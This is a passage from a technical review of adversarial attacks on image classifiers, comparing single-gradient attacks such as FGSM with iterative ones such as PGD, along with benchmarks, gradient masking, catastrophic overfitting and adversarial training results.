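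Sotoudeh and Thakur say that this falsifies the core assumption of the linear explanation, which they take to be that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear piece. That reading is strict, since the plot by Goodfellow and colleagues already had visible bends. Crossing many pieces would also do little to weaken a fixed-direction attack if the gradients in those pieces were nearly the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised this, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighting longer pieces more heavily. The average error was above 250%.

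This figure mixes changes in direction with changes in length, so it is less decisive than it looks. If the error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original gradient, a later gradient that points the same way but is 3.5 times as long gives an error of 250%, even though FGSM's direction would still be the best one. A cross-entropy gradient, which FGSM normally uses, can easily grow that much as the model loses confidence. The result does show that the original gradient is a poor guide to how far the attacker has to go, but it doesn't establish how poor a guide it is to the best direction.

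Another experiment in the same paper suggests that counting pieces exaggerates the nonlinearity. Along the much longer line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 picture, three networks had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces. Between 92 and 223 evenly spaced gradients were enough to estimate the effect of the average gradient to within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. Most of the bends must therefore be small or partly cancel each other.

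Researchers still use the simpler trace. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) records the drop in the true class's score as FGSM's ε grows, draws a straight line between the ends of the curve, and measures how far the curve departs from that line. This method works on any differentiable network, including ones with no linear pieces to count, but it tracks only one class's score along one direction.

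### The Noise Sensitivity Score

Agarwal and colleagues used the slope along a fixed direction to estimate how far an image is from an error. Their Noise Sensitivity Score (NSS) is the gap between two classes divided by the rate at which the gap closes:

NSS = min over j ≠ t of (yⱼ − yₜ) / (sₜ − sⱼ)

Here yᵢ is an error value for class i, and the model predicts the class t with the lowest error value. The rate sᵢ is the change in yᵢ per unit of L2 length along the attack's direction. A low NSS means that a small step in this direction should make the model misclassify the input.

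In the panda picture, panda leads gibbon by 1.7 and lemur by 3.0. Taking each error value as minus the class's score, suppose moving along V closes the gibbon gap at a rate of 1.6 and the lemur gap at 2.5. Gibbon's score should then match panda's after 1.7/1.6 = 1.06 units, and lemur's after 3.0/2.5 = 1.20, so the NSS is 1.06. DeepFool targeted lemur because it could use the best direction for each class, whereas the NSS is measured only along V, where gibbon is closer.

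If a gap widens along V, Agarwal and colleagues assign that class the maximum value, which they set at 100. They say a fixed-direction attack can't succeed on an input where every gap widens. This is true only if the rates stay the same along the whole ray, but a gap that widens at first may narrow further out.

They compute the rates from the gradients of all the class scores, either at the original input or after an initial step along V. The size of this step affects the metric in the two-component example, although they say it doesn't. From the origin, the margin of 1 falls at a rate of 1.5 per unit of L∞ size along FGSM's ray, so the predicted distance is 0.667. After an initial step of 0.3, which is past the bend, the margin is 0.45 and the rate is 3.5, which predicts another 0.129 and gives the exact total distance of 0.429.

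To validate the score, Agarwal and colleagues perturbed each image at a low noise level and recorded the NSS of those the model still classified correctly. They then raised the noise in three stages, to 2.5 times the initial level on CIFAR and ImageNet and four times on MNIST. In every combination of model, dataset and attack, the images the model then misclassified were mainly those with the lowest scores. The score separated misclassified images from the rest less cleanly at the highest noise level, as they expected from a linear approximation. For larger perturbations, they suggest averaging the rates at several lengths, still with V fixed.

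The slope near the start of a ray therefore helps predict which images will fail further along it. It does not show whether a different ray would have been shorter, and Agarwal and colleagues left the extension to recomputed-direction attacks for future work.

### Skewness and error rates

To summarise a whole dataset, Agarwal and colleagues take all the scores below 5 and calculate their skewness:

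γ = [√(n(n − 1)) / (n − 2)] · [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)³] / [mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²]^(3/2)

where the xᵢ are the n scores and x̄ is their mean. A high value means that the scores bunch near the low end with a long tail above, so many images should be easy to attack. The table gives some of their results. The arrows run from the lowest noise level to the highest, which is 0.05 to 0.2 on MNIST and 0.3/256 to 0.75/256 on the other datasets.

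| Model and dataset | Error with no attack | Error under FGM | Error under FGSM | Skewness, FGM / FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.77% | 20.24% → 48.30% | 5.62% → 45.41% | 0.392 / 0.207 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.51% | 18.52% → 33.83% | 12.99% → 26.98% | 0.893 / 0.657 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 5.90% | 18.24% → 36.45% | 13.26% → 26.75% | 0.973 / 0.656 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 25.78% | 86.83% → 94.35% | 79.26% → 93.52% | 1.208 / 1.205 |
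| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 22.65% | 64.40% → 73.95% | 57.28% → 70.58% | 0.309 / 0.337 |

For all eight pairs of dataset and attack, ranking the models by skewness gives the same order as ranking them by error rate at the highest noise level. Error rates at the lowest level predict this order less well, because they reverse ResNet-18 and VGG-13 in all four CIFAR pairs. But each pair has only three or four models, and some differences are tiny, such as 26.98% against 26.75%.

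Skewness is less suitable for comparing datasets because it describes the shape of a distribution, not its position. If every image became harder to attack by the same amount, skewness would change only because some images passed the cut-off of 5. Under FGSM, a small MNIST network had a skewness of 1.74 and an error rate of 17% at the lowest noise level, while VGG-19 on ImageNet had a skewness of 1.20 and an error rate of 79%.

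The noise levels also make the error rates limited evidence about fixed directions. The highest level on CIFAR and ImageNet is less than a tenth of the common budget of 8/255, and by the curvature bounds, recomputing the direction should matter least for such short steps.

FGM's higher error rates may also come from larger perturbations. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 components, FGSM's perturbation has an L2 length of about 388ε. By the paper's formula, FGM's perturbation has the same length only if the gradient's length is about 388.

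Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the gradient. Even if they rescaled it to equal L2 length, the results wouldn't show that FGM is the stronger attack under an L∞ budget.

### Near-linearity at medium distances

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that how close a ReLU network is to linear depends on the distance from the input. The network is exactly linear over very short distances and highly nonlinear over long ones. They claim that it is almost linear at the "mesoscopic" scale in between, which is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

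To choose target classes, MALT takes each of the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and divides the gap between its score and the correct class's score by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. DeepFool computes the same ratio at every step, while MALT computes it only once, at the original image. The NSS has the same form, but its denominator is the speed along one given direction. MALT then runs a 100-step targeted attack toward each of the nine classes with the smallest ratios, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

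Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that picks its nine target classes by score alone. On robustly trained CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on several more. For one of those extra images, the successful target class had only the 52nd-highest score. MALT takes 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, and AutoAttack takes 9,727.

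This is good evidence that an attacker can use the original gradients to choose a target class. It is much weaker evidence that they give the perturbation direction, since APGD recomputes the gradient 100 times for each target. The gradients can change enough to spoil a single step without changing the order of the classes. Melamed and colleagues say the success of multi-step attacks shows that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale, though they also report that a linear approximation predicts the outputs well after random and adversarial steps.

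They prove near-linearity for a trained network in a restricted setting. The network has two layers and a smooth activation, training changes only the first layer, and all the training images lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Each training step changes the weights only within that subspace, because the update is a weighted sum of training images. The weights keep their random starting values in directions perpendicular to that subspace, and the gradient in those directions changes little for the same reasons as in the random networks of the previous section.

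As with those theorems, the constants are too large for the bound to be useful at common image sizes. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 network has 2,000 hidden units, that 2,000 input directions contain no data, and that the activation's smoothness constant is 1. For a perturbation of length 1, the bound that holds with 99% probability allows the gradient to change by about 1.6. If the activation's slope never exceeds 1, the gradient's guaranteed minimum length is less than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a complete reversal.

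The near-linearity claim and the ExactLine results conflict less than they seem to. MALT's attack results come from robustly trained models, where Sotoudeh and Thakur found far fewer linear pieces. The two papers also measure different things, since MALT relies on the gradients of class scores, which, unlike a cross-entropy gradient, need not grow as the model loses confidence.

### How exceptional is the direction?

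If many directions near the attack's own also cause an error, the attacker doesn't need a very accurate gradient. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* tests this with 256 noisy samples per image, each the same size as the attack's perturbation and clustered around its direction more tightly as κ rises. The study reports the smallest κ at which a quarter of the samples cause an error on average, so a lower number means a broader region of failure. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 4/255:

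| Attack | Gradients | Attack success | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 92.9% | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 99.9% | 54 |
| PGD | 5 | 99.9% | 153 |
| PGD | 20 | 100% | 244 |

PGD found an error for nearly every image, but its directions were much more unusual than FGSM's. For most images on this network, then, the attacker did not need the precise direction that PGD finds. On ViT-B, a transformer-based image classifier, FGSM succeeded on only 64.5% of images and 20-step PGD on 99.7%, so a single direction at this length was not enough for many images.

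Recomputing the gradient doesn't by itself lead to such narrow directions. MI-FGSM computed ten gradients and needed almost the same κ as FGSM. Momentum may have kept MI-FGSM closer to its first direction, but its steps were also smaller than PGD's (0.4/255 versus 2/255), so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

The contrast also depends on the norm. At an L2 budget of 1.0 on ResNet-50, the κ needed for a quarter of the samples to cause an error was 39 for FGSM and 68 for 20-step PGD. By the study's formula for the average angle, the samples were then about 84° from FGSM's direction and 80° from PGD's. Random noise would be at about 90°, so a slight bias towards either direction was enough to cause errors at this rate.

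In the same experiments, doubling the L∞ budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered FGSM's success rate from 92.9% to 90.9% on ResNet-50, from 97.7% to 96.2% on VGG-16 and from 87.1% to 83.8% on WideResNet-101. The rate rose only on ViT-B, to 70.1%. Apart from clipping, FGSM uses the same direction at both budgets, so at least 2% of the images must have fooled ResNet-50 at the smaller budget but not at the larger one. Wrong answers on these networks are therefore less stable along FGSM's ray than they were for the single digit that Goodfellow and colleagues traced. An attacker who tries only the largest allowed step will miss some errors that a line search would find.

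## Attacks on a known model: success, perturbation size and cost

Recomputing the gradient usually helps the attacker a great deal on classifiers not trained to resist attacks. The new direction's share of that advantage is harder to determine, because most published comparisons also change the loss, the target class or the step size.

### Inception v3 at a set budget

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. FGSM raised the model's error rate from about 22% to between 63% and 69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The iterative least-likely-class method raised it to over 99%.

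Unlike FGSM, the iterative least-likely-class method recomputes the gradient and pushes the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, rather than away from the true class. Any wrong label counts as an error, even if it isn't the target class. Two other attacks in the same paper each make only one of these two changes. The basic iterative method recomputes the gradient but still pushes away from the true class, and a one-step version of the least-likely-class attack pushes towards the least likely class but computes the gradient only once.

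| Attack | Gradients at ε = 16 | Error at ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (away from the true class) | 1 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 1 | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Basic iterative method (away from the true class) | 20 | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 20 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

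The FGSM row comes from a model at an earlier stage of training, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.

At ε = 16, recomputing the gradient adds about 11 points to the error rate when the attack moves away from the true class, and 29 when it moves towards the least likely class. Switching from the first objective to the second adds 7 points for the one-step attack and 25 for the iterative one. Making both changes adds 36 points, twice the sum of their separate effects. Comparing FGSM with the 99% figure therefore greatly overstates the effect of recomputing alone. At ε = 4, a single step towards the least likely class caused slightly more errors than five steps away from the true class.

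The basic iterative method looks stronger by top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the true class is missing from the model's five best guesses. At ε = 16, its top-5 error was 71.2%, against 42.8% for the single step towards the least likely class. The iterative attack usually either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place. The true class ended up in second to fifth place for only about 3% of images, compared with 28% after the single step.

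In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested perturbation budgets (ε) of up to 128. The model's accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32, then fell slowly to almost zero. At such budgets, the noise makes the image unrecognisable even to people, so the errors are little evidence about the effect of the direction. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM below ε = 48 but stopped improving above it.

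The step rule described earlier may explain part of this plateau. For ε of 16 or more, it allowed only ε + 4 steps of size 1, so a pixel could take at most two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge of its range, however large the budget. Kurakin and colleagues noticed at ε = 32 that the iterative attacks didn't always end on the edge of the allowed region, whereas FGSM always uses the full budget except where pixel values are clipped. So at large budgets, the comparison was partly between smaller iterative perturbations and larger FGSM ones.

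### Converting success rates and perturbation sizes

Researchers mostly report success rates at a fixed budget for FGSM and PGD, but average or median perturbation sizes for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. To compare them, we need the size of the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each image. An attack's success rate at ε is the share of images for which this size is at most ε, and its median size is the budget at which it succeeds on half the images.

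Suppose attack A needs L∞ perturbations of size 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 (in units of 1/255) to succeed on five images, and attack B needs 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7. A has the smaller median, 3 against 4. At a budget of 4, both succeed on 60% of the images. At a budget of 8, A succeeds on 80% and B on all of them. None of these summaries is enough to rank the attacks at other budgets.

A single run at a fixed budget gives only one point on this curve. Running the attack at several budgets and recording the smallest one that succeeds for each image gives the rest. This also corrects for images on which an attack succeeds at 4/255 but fails at 8/255, as sometimes happens with FGSM.

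The norms have to match as well. A perturbation of L2 length 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L∞ size from about 2.3/255, if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 components, to 0.5, if it changes only one. We therefore can't infer DeepFool's success rate at an L∞ budget from a small average L2 length.

### AttackBench: one ceiling for every attack

*AttackBench* does this conversion for all its attacks. Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. An attack's optimality is

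optimality = (box − area for this attack) / (box − area for the ideal attack)

where the box is the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded, up to the budget at which the ideal attack fools the model on every image.

For example, suppose a model classifies three images correctly and the ideal attack needs perturbations of size 1, 2 and 3. The box has an area of 3 and the ideal curve has an area of 2. An attack that needs sizes 1, 3 and 4 has an area of 7/3, because the measurement stops at 3. Its optimality is therefore (3 − 7/3)/(3 − 2), or 67%.

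Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, the software returns correct predictions and zero gradients, and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Attacks that need a perturbation budget divide their passes among ten search rounds. Cinà and colleagues also shortened Carlini-Wagner, most versions of which default to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. Attacks can still use very different numbers of gradients within the limit.

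These are some results for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, WideResNet-28-10:

| Attack and software | Norm | Backward passes | Optimality | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, TorchAttacks | L∞ | 20 | 56.2% | 7.8 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | L∞ | 47 | 67.0% | 12.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | L∞ | 756 | 61.0% | 206.6 |
| PGD, AdvLib | L∞ | 990 | 96.9% | 260.9 |
| BIM, Foolbox | L∞ | 990 | 98.4% | 692.3 |
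| Targeted APGD, original code | L∞ | 659 | 99.5% | 626.1 |
| FGM, Foolbox | L2 | 20 | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | L2 | 80 | 67.2% | 21.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | L2 | 780 | 95.8% | 209.5 |
| DDN, Foolbox | L2 | 1,000 | 98.0% | 262.3 |

All of these attacks fooled the model on at least 98% of images. This is consistent with FGSM's much lower rates on Inception v3, because *AttackBench* counts a success with a perturbation of any size. FGSM eventually fools the model on 99.8% of these images, but it usually needs a larger perturbation than the iterative attacks.

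DeepFool did better than a search along the original direction under both norms, which it did not do in the two-component example with the original margin. On this network, its later gradients and its choice of the nearest class evidently made up for any overshooting. Carlini-Wagner came close to the best attacks under L2, the norm in its usual objective, but did little better than FGSM under L∞.

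Targeted APGD ranked first under L∞ across the five CIFAR-10 models, four of which have defences. Its average optimality was 97.6%, compared with 97.5% for ordinary APGD. FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were among the five worst. Under L2, DDN (decoupling direction and norm) ranked first. It controls the perturbation's length separately from the direction, which it recomputes at each step.

Middling optimality scores can be misleading. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended model, and its success rate was only 5.2%, probably from images that the model already got wrong. It still scored 66.0% on L∞ optimality, higher than FGSM, although an attack that finds no perturbations should score about zero. Comparisons are safer when limited to attacks that succeeded on nearly every image.

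The running times also depend heavily on the software. TorchAttacks ran the FGSM search in 7.8 seconds, while four other libraries took between 30 and 32 seconds for the same search with the same 20 backward passes. PGD took 261 seconds in AdvLib and 799 in ART, with almost the same number of passes. Gradient counts are therefore a better measure of how much computation an algorithm needs than running times from different programs.

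### The same number of gradients, a different loss

Ozbulak and colleagues compared ways to compute the steps of a targeted attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Every attack recomputed its gradient, so the differences came from the loss and how the attack turned the gradient into a step. They ran the comparison twice, once multiplying every step by the same constant and once rescaling every step to the same total absolute change.

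| Source of the step | Iterations needed, same multiplier | Iterations needed, equal step size |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Signs of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Gradient of the target's score | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini-Wagner's difference of scores | 126 | 95 |

The sign step was the fastest when all methods used the same multiplier, because it was larger, but the slowest when the steps were equal in size. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that taking signs is the least effective option, but this result depends on measuring step size as the sum of absolute changes. For a linear loss whose gradient entries are independent draws from a zero-mean normal distribution, a gradient step gains about 57% more than a sign step of equal size by this measure. Under an L∞ limit, the sign step gains more, as shown earlier.

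They also found that Carlini-Wagner's loss adds little to the attack's running time. 250 iterations took 5.8 seconds with this loss and 5.6 seconds with cross-entropy. The attack is slow because it repeatedly searches for a smaller perturbation.

The gradient of cross-entropy is tiny when the model is confident in the true class, which is where an untargeted attack usually starts, and extra iterations cannot fix this. In a targeted attack, the gradient fades only near the end, once the model confidently predicts the target class. Taking the signs of the gradient restores the step's length, but only if the signs are computed correctly.

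Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study what rounding does to these small gradients. For an untargeted attack, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where z denotes the class scores, p the probabilities, y the true class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. With two classes and a lead of 20 for the true class, 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The ordinary 32-bit number format can't represent a number that close to 1, so the computer may store p_y as exactly 1. The first term then disappears, while the second can survive because the format is much finer near zero. The attack still raises the wrong class's score but no longer lowers the true one's, so rounding has changed its direction as well as its size. If a step made from this gradient hardly reduces the lead,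 the next gradient will have the same fault.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by multiplying all the scores by c = t/Δ before computing the loss, where Δ is the gap between the two highest scores. They treat c as a constant when differentiating. With two classes, the gradient of the score gap is then multiplied by

(t/Δ) / (1 + eᵗ)

which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. For a lead of 20 this factor is about 0.014, nearly seven million times its size without the rescaling. An earlier version of their loss used t = 1, where the factor is only about 3% below its maximum. The new version calculates the best t at each step, and the two rarely differed by more than 0.1 percentage points in their tests.

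Those tests used models that already had defences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. With 100 PGD steps for each loss and an L∞ budget of 8/255, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss lowered accuracy under attack by 0.6 to 3.2 points on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 models. On the remaining model, it lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 40.1%. The Carlini-Wagner loss also reached 40.1% on that model, but it was less effective than cross-entropy on three of the others.

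Yu and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's failures to rounding, but with more than two classes their rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong class in the gradient. This could improve the attack even in exact arithmetic. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects.

Rounding is also at best a partial explanation for why about a quarter of the ImageNet images survived the basic iterative method. It would fit the success of the least-likely-class attack, whose cross-entropy gradient is large when the model is confident in the true class. But Kurakin and colleagues by default trained Inception v3 with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, so the true class probably didn't lead the others by enough for 32-bit rounding to erase many gradients.

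### Reinforcement learning: robust or hard to optimise against?

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, from June 2026, reports a large gain in accuracy under attack without adversarial training. The classifier picks a class at random from its own probabilities, or sometimes uniformly, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, against 5% with ordinary training. Its accuracy without an attack was only 2 to 3 points lower.

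The reward doesn't require correct answers on nearby images. Averaged over the random choices, the training update is the usual cross-entropy update multiplied by the probability of picking the correct class. Training therefore gives less weight to images whose correct class the model is unlikely to pick, and nothing in the objective directly moves the decision boundary away from an image.

The study finds that the resulting input gradients are smaller and change direction more erratically, and argues that both properties make PGD steps ineffective. The smaller size should matter less than the study suggests, because a sign step keeps its length unless rounding turns some of the gradient's entries into zeros. The erratic direction is a more convincing explanation, because PGD relies on recomputing the direction at each step.

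In the study's transfer test, adversarial examples computed on an ordinarily trained network still fooled the one trained with reinforcement learning, so small harmful perturbations existed that PGD had failed to find. The 56% mainly reflects harder optimisation, a form of gradient masking. The study also states that adversarial regions persist around the images.

The study has better evidence for a second model, which combines reinforcement learning with adversarial training. Under APGD with cross-entropy loss, this model kept 36.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training with ordinary learning. Since the attack uses cross-entropy, this gap could also come from poor gradients. But the study reports that the combined model also did best against transferred examples and against Square Attack, a random search. Neither attack uses the target's gradients, so the combined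 model probably is more robust to some extent.

### What the extra gradients buy

The first dozen or so gradients seem to bring much of the improvement. A trust-region attack adjusts the size of each step to how accurate its local approximation of the model is. On *AttackBench*'s undefended CIFAR-10 model, it reached an L∞ optimality of 84.9% with 14 backward passes in 3.5 seconds. FGSM's search reached 56.2% with effectively one gradient, while BIM reached 98.4% with 990 backward passes. These are different algorithms, so the figures don't show how a single attack improves with more gradients. They are consistent with the 2026 ResNet-50 results described earlier, where five PGD steps fooled the model on nearly every image.

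After that, computing more gradients mostly shortens perturbations or fools the model on the last few images. Yu and colleagues compared their 100-step attack with AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 iterations. On 14 of their 15 CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points more than the 100-step attack did. On the remaining model, it lowered accuracy by 7.3 points more, so a short attack can still make a model look considerably more robust than it is.

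A badly chosen step size can waste hundreds of gradient computations. Under L2, ART's version of BIM used 788 backward passes on the undefended model and reached an optimality of 34.2%, below the 45.5% of the FGM search, which uses one gradient. Foolbox's version reached 97.4% with 990 backward passes. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step length. None of the first-placed attacks kept a fixed step size.

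The loss can matter just as much. On ImageNet, APGD's average L∞ optimality was 97.0% in AdvLib's version and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses a loss based on a rescaled difference between class scores, while the original code used cross-entropy. The programs may differ in other ways too, and the original code did slightly better on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, so changing the loss doesn't help everywhere.

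Random restarts use gradient computations that could otherwise go to a longer run. ART's APGD used five random starts and AdvLib's used one. Under an L1 budget on the undefended model, ART's version reached an optimality of 12%, against 93% for AdvLib's. Cinà and colleagues explain that the restarts used up the allowed gradient computations before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets. A restart is worthwhile when every gradient along the current path points in the same wrong direction, as in the two-component example with a perturbation budget of 0.25.

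## Training against each kind of attack

For each batch of training images, adversarial training computes perturbations against the model's current weights, adds them to the images and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Single-step training computes the perturbations with FGSM or another one-gradient attack, while multi-step training uses an attack such as PGD. Networks trained on one fixed direction per image have repeatedly become almost immune to that direction while remaining defenceless against attacks that recompute it.

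### How a model can defeat an attack without becoming robust

The goal of adversarial training is a low loss under the worst perturbation in the budget:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max L(x + δ, y) for ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Finding this maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so single-step training uses the loss at FGSM's perturbation instead. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a network can then reach a low training loss without becoming robust. It only needs a gradient at the original image that leads FGSM to a weak perturbation. Training can produce such a gradient because FGSM's direction depends on the same weights that training adjusts.

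A margin with one input component shows how small the change can be. Suppose that m(x) = 1 − 5x, the input starts at 0 and the budget is 0.4. FGSM moves to 0.4, where the margin is −1, and the attack succeeds. Now add a small term:

m(x) = 1 − 5x + 6·clip(x, −0.01, 0.01)

The clip function's output stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so the new term never changes the margin by more than 0.06. But the margin is now 1 + x close to the original input, so FGSM moves the wrong way, to −0.4, where the margin is 2.94. The perturbation of 0.4 still works, with a margin of −0.94.

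Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist nearby, but the gradients point in the wrong direction. Recomputing the gradient doesn't always solve this. Two gradient steps of 0.2 lead from 0 to −0.2 and back to 0, so the attack fails. If the attacker first moves 0.2 in a random direction and then takes one gradient step of 0.2, the gradient step always goes the right way. Half the time, the attack ends at 0.4 and succeeds.

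### Single-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with batches of 32 images, half of them perturbed by a single step towards the least likely class. They drew a random ε of up to 16 for each perturbed image, because networks trained at one ε became robust only to that value. The table shows top-1 accuracy at ε = 16.

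| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The network became almost fully robust to the attack used in training, but it still misclassified nearly every image under the iterative version of that attack. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network under the basic iterative method at all four budgets tested. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this lowered accuracy on unperturbed images without making the network robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

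They avoided FGSM in training because of an effect they call label leaking, in which networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than unperturbed ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, which produces a simple, predictable pattern that a network can learn to recognise and use to find the right answer.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack was iterative, presumably because iterative perturbations are more varied. On MNIST, Kurakin and colleagues found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused. They recommend using the model's own prediction instead of the true label when testing with FGSM.

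### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, but on the adversarially trained version it reached only 7%. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so they were almost at right angles. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the single-step attack weakened because the gradient pointed in a less useful direction, not because it had vanished.

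They then tested an attack that takes a random step of half the budget, computes one gradient there and uses the other half of the budget to follow its signs. These are the error rates at ε = 16/256:

| Attack | Gradients | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, single-step training | Inception ResNet v2, single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
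| Two steps from the original image | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, the random step more than doubled the error rate and beat the attack that used two gradients. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The two-gradient attack did better on the other trained network, so the conclusion applies only to Inception v3. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the random step from that of the extra gradient.

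Training on this attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained on it reached over 90% accuracy against it but only 18% against 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues reduced masking more successfully by taking some training perturbations from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network can't change. On two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, and two gradient steps again did better than a random step followed by one gradient step. Multi-step attacks with full access to the networks still defeated both.

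### Recomputing the direction during training

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to compute the training perturbations. If training distorts the loss surface near the image, PGD can still find a harmful direction from the gradients at later points, so the distortion no longer guarantees a low training loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested each network with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts and averaged the results over five training runs. Networks trained with FGSM to the end had 0.00% accuracy under this attack, compared with 50.48% for networks trained with ten-step PGD.

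To isolate the effect of direction, they also trained networks on PGD perturbations after moving every component to +ε or −ε, the values FGSM uses. These perturbations had the same size and form as FGSM's, but their signs came from ten gradients instead of one. The networks kept 50.64%, so more varied perturbation sizes don't explain the success of PGD training.

Recomputing the direction lowers the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. In experiments, two-step PGD training also collapsed, although at larger perturbation budgets than FGSM training. Each extra step also adds a forward and backward pass. Counting the pass that updates the weights, training with a ten-step attack needs eleven forward and backward passes per batch, compared with two for FGSM.

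### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step training by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. This gave robustness comparable to PGD training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and an epoch took about as much computation as two ordinary ones. They also identified catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains some robustness during single-step training and then suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks.

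Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one collapse around epoch 23 of plain FGSM training, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. On that network, using one gradient raised the loss almost as much as using several, as expected in theory when the loss is nearly linear. FGSM training worked while the gap between the attacks was this small, but the gap had grown by the end of the collapse.

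Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

They also dispute why the random start helps, arguing that it shortens the perturbation on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended settings produce perturbations with about the same L2 length as plain FGSM at 7/255. When training was stopped before any collapse, accuracy was 45.35% with plain FGSM at 7/255, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain FGSM at 8/255. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was zero at 10/255.

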